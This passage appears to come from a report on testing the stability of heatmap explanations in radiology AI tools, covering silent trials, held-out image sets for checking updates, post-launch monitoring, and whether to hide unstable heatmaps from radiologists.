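Before recruiting 140 radiologists, researchers should find out how often clinicians would see a heatmap move. They can do this with a silent run, in which the tool processes new patients' images as they arrive but clinicians don't see its output.

Silent runs can reveal serious problems. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

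*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that did something similar with chest X-ray software, keeping its output from radiologists and reviewing it afterwards. There is no standard way to conduct such a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found large differences in method and a lack of clear guidelines.

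To study stability, the team would look for new images that radiologists normally view beside an earlier one and whose reports describe no change. For example, if 20 radiologists read 5,000 radiographs a month, 300 of those radiographs meet this description, and the heatmap moves to another lobe or organ in 30 of the 300, each radiologist would see an average of 1.5 moved heatmaps a month. A reader in the unstable arm sees 20 in one session, more than a year's worth. If readers don't react to that many, instability at the hospital's rate is unlikely to matter much. If they do, the effect at work may still be much smaller or take years to build up.

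A silent run can't show whether anyone would notice these changes, because clinicians don't see the tool's output. After the reader study, a hospital could let a few radiologists use the tool with real patients, which is the stage DECIDE-AI covers. Vasey and colleagues warn that such studies are usually too small to show that a tool works. These studies can still reveal practical problems, such as a viewer that never shows two heatmaps at once.

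### A fixed set of images, and monitoring after launch

A hospital also needs a way to check each update without repeating the trial. It could set aside about 300 archived cases with known diagnoses, including repeat radiographs, and run the old and new versions of the tool on all of them. Staff would count the findings that changed, then the heatmaps that moved even though the finding stayed the same. A radiologist could judge whether the new heatmap locations made more sense than the old ones. If many didn't, the hospital could delay the update or ask a small group of readers to try it first.

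The vendor shouldn't have these images, because it could train or adjust the tool on them. The hospital should add some new cases every year as scanners and patients change, but keep the original ones so it can still compare versions. It should rerun the set even when the network hasn't changed. DECIDE-AI defines an AI system as the algorithm together with its software and hardware, and new display software alone can change how a heatmap looks.

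Once the tool is in use, the hospital can track how often heatmaps move between comparable images and how often radiologists overrule the finding when the heatmap moves. If radiologists overrule 30% of findings after a heatmap moves and 12% otherwise, instability may have caused the difference. But the difference could also come from very ill patients, whose radiographs are hard to read and whose images technicians repeat more often. For some patients, later scans and biopsies can show which overruled findings were right.

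It is uncertain how many hospitals would do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of oversight after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

### Showing no explanation

If a heatmap is unstable, the simplest remedy is not to show it. Radiologists then can't mistake it for a reliable guide, and the finding stays the same. They might not lose much, because the evidence that explanations improve decisions is mixed. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's second experiment, people who saw explanations of individual predictions didn't follow the AI any more selectively than people who saw only its predictions. But only nine people saw those explanations, so the result is weak support for leaving them out.

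The order of tests that Lago and colleagues propose lets developers drop unstable explanations before clinicians see them. But if every developer did this, nobody would find out whether the instability mattered to clinicians.

Withholding a heatmap also has drawbacks. Radiologists lose help in finding abnormalities that are easy to overlook, such as the rib fractures in the ChestAId experiment. They may also miss faults in the AI that, as Visser and colleagues note, explanations can reveal. If a heatmap jumps because the network itself is erratic, hiding the heatmap doesn't fix the network. The vendor's engineers and the hospital's physicists should therefore keep access to the heatmaps even if radiologists don't. A detection tool's boxes can't be withheld, because they are the finding.

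Another option is to hide only the unstable heatmaps. The software could slightly alter each new radiograph 20 times, compare the resulting heatmaps and, if they differ too much, replace the heatmap with a note that no reliable explanation is available. This takes about 20 times as much computing per image. Radiologists may also read the note as a warning about the finding, which would help them only if the tool's findings are wrong more often when its heatmaps are unstable.

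A third arm without heatmaps would show whether readers do best with stable heatmaps, unstable heatmaps or none. With two comparisons against the stable arm, each tested at a stricter significance level of 2.5%, the illustrative trial would need 84 readers per arm, or 252 in total. If readers did as well without heatmaps as with stable ones, the vendor could remove them with little effect on diagnosis. If unstable heatmaps led to worse decisions than none, the vendor should hide them until it had fixed them. But if readers did better with unstable heatmaps than with none, removing them would harm patients, even if the heatmaps had scored badly in bench tests.
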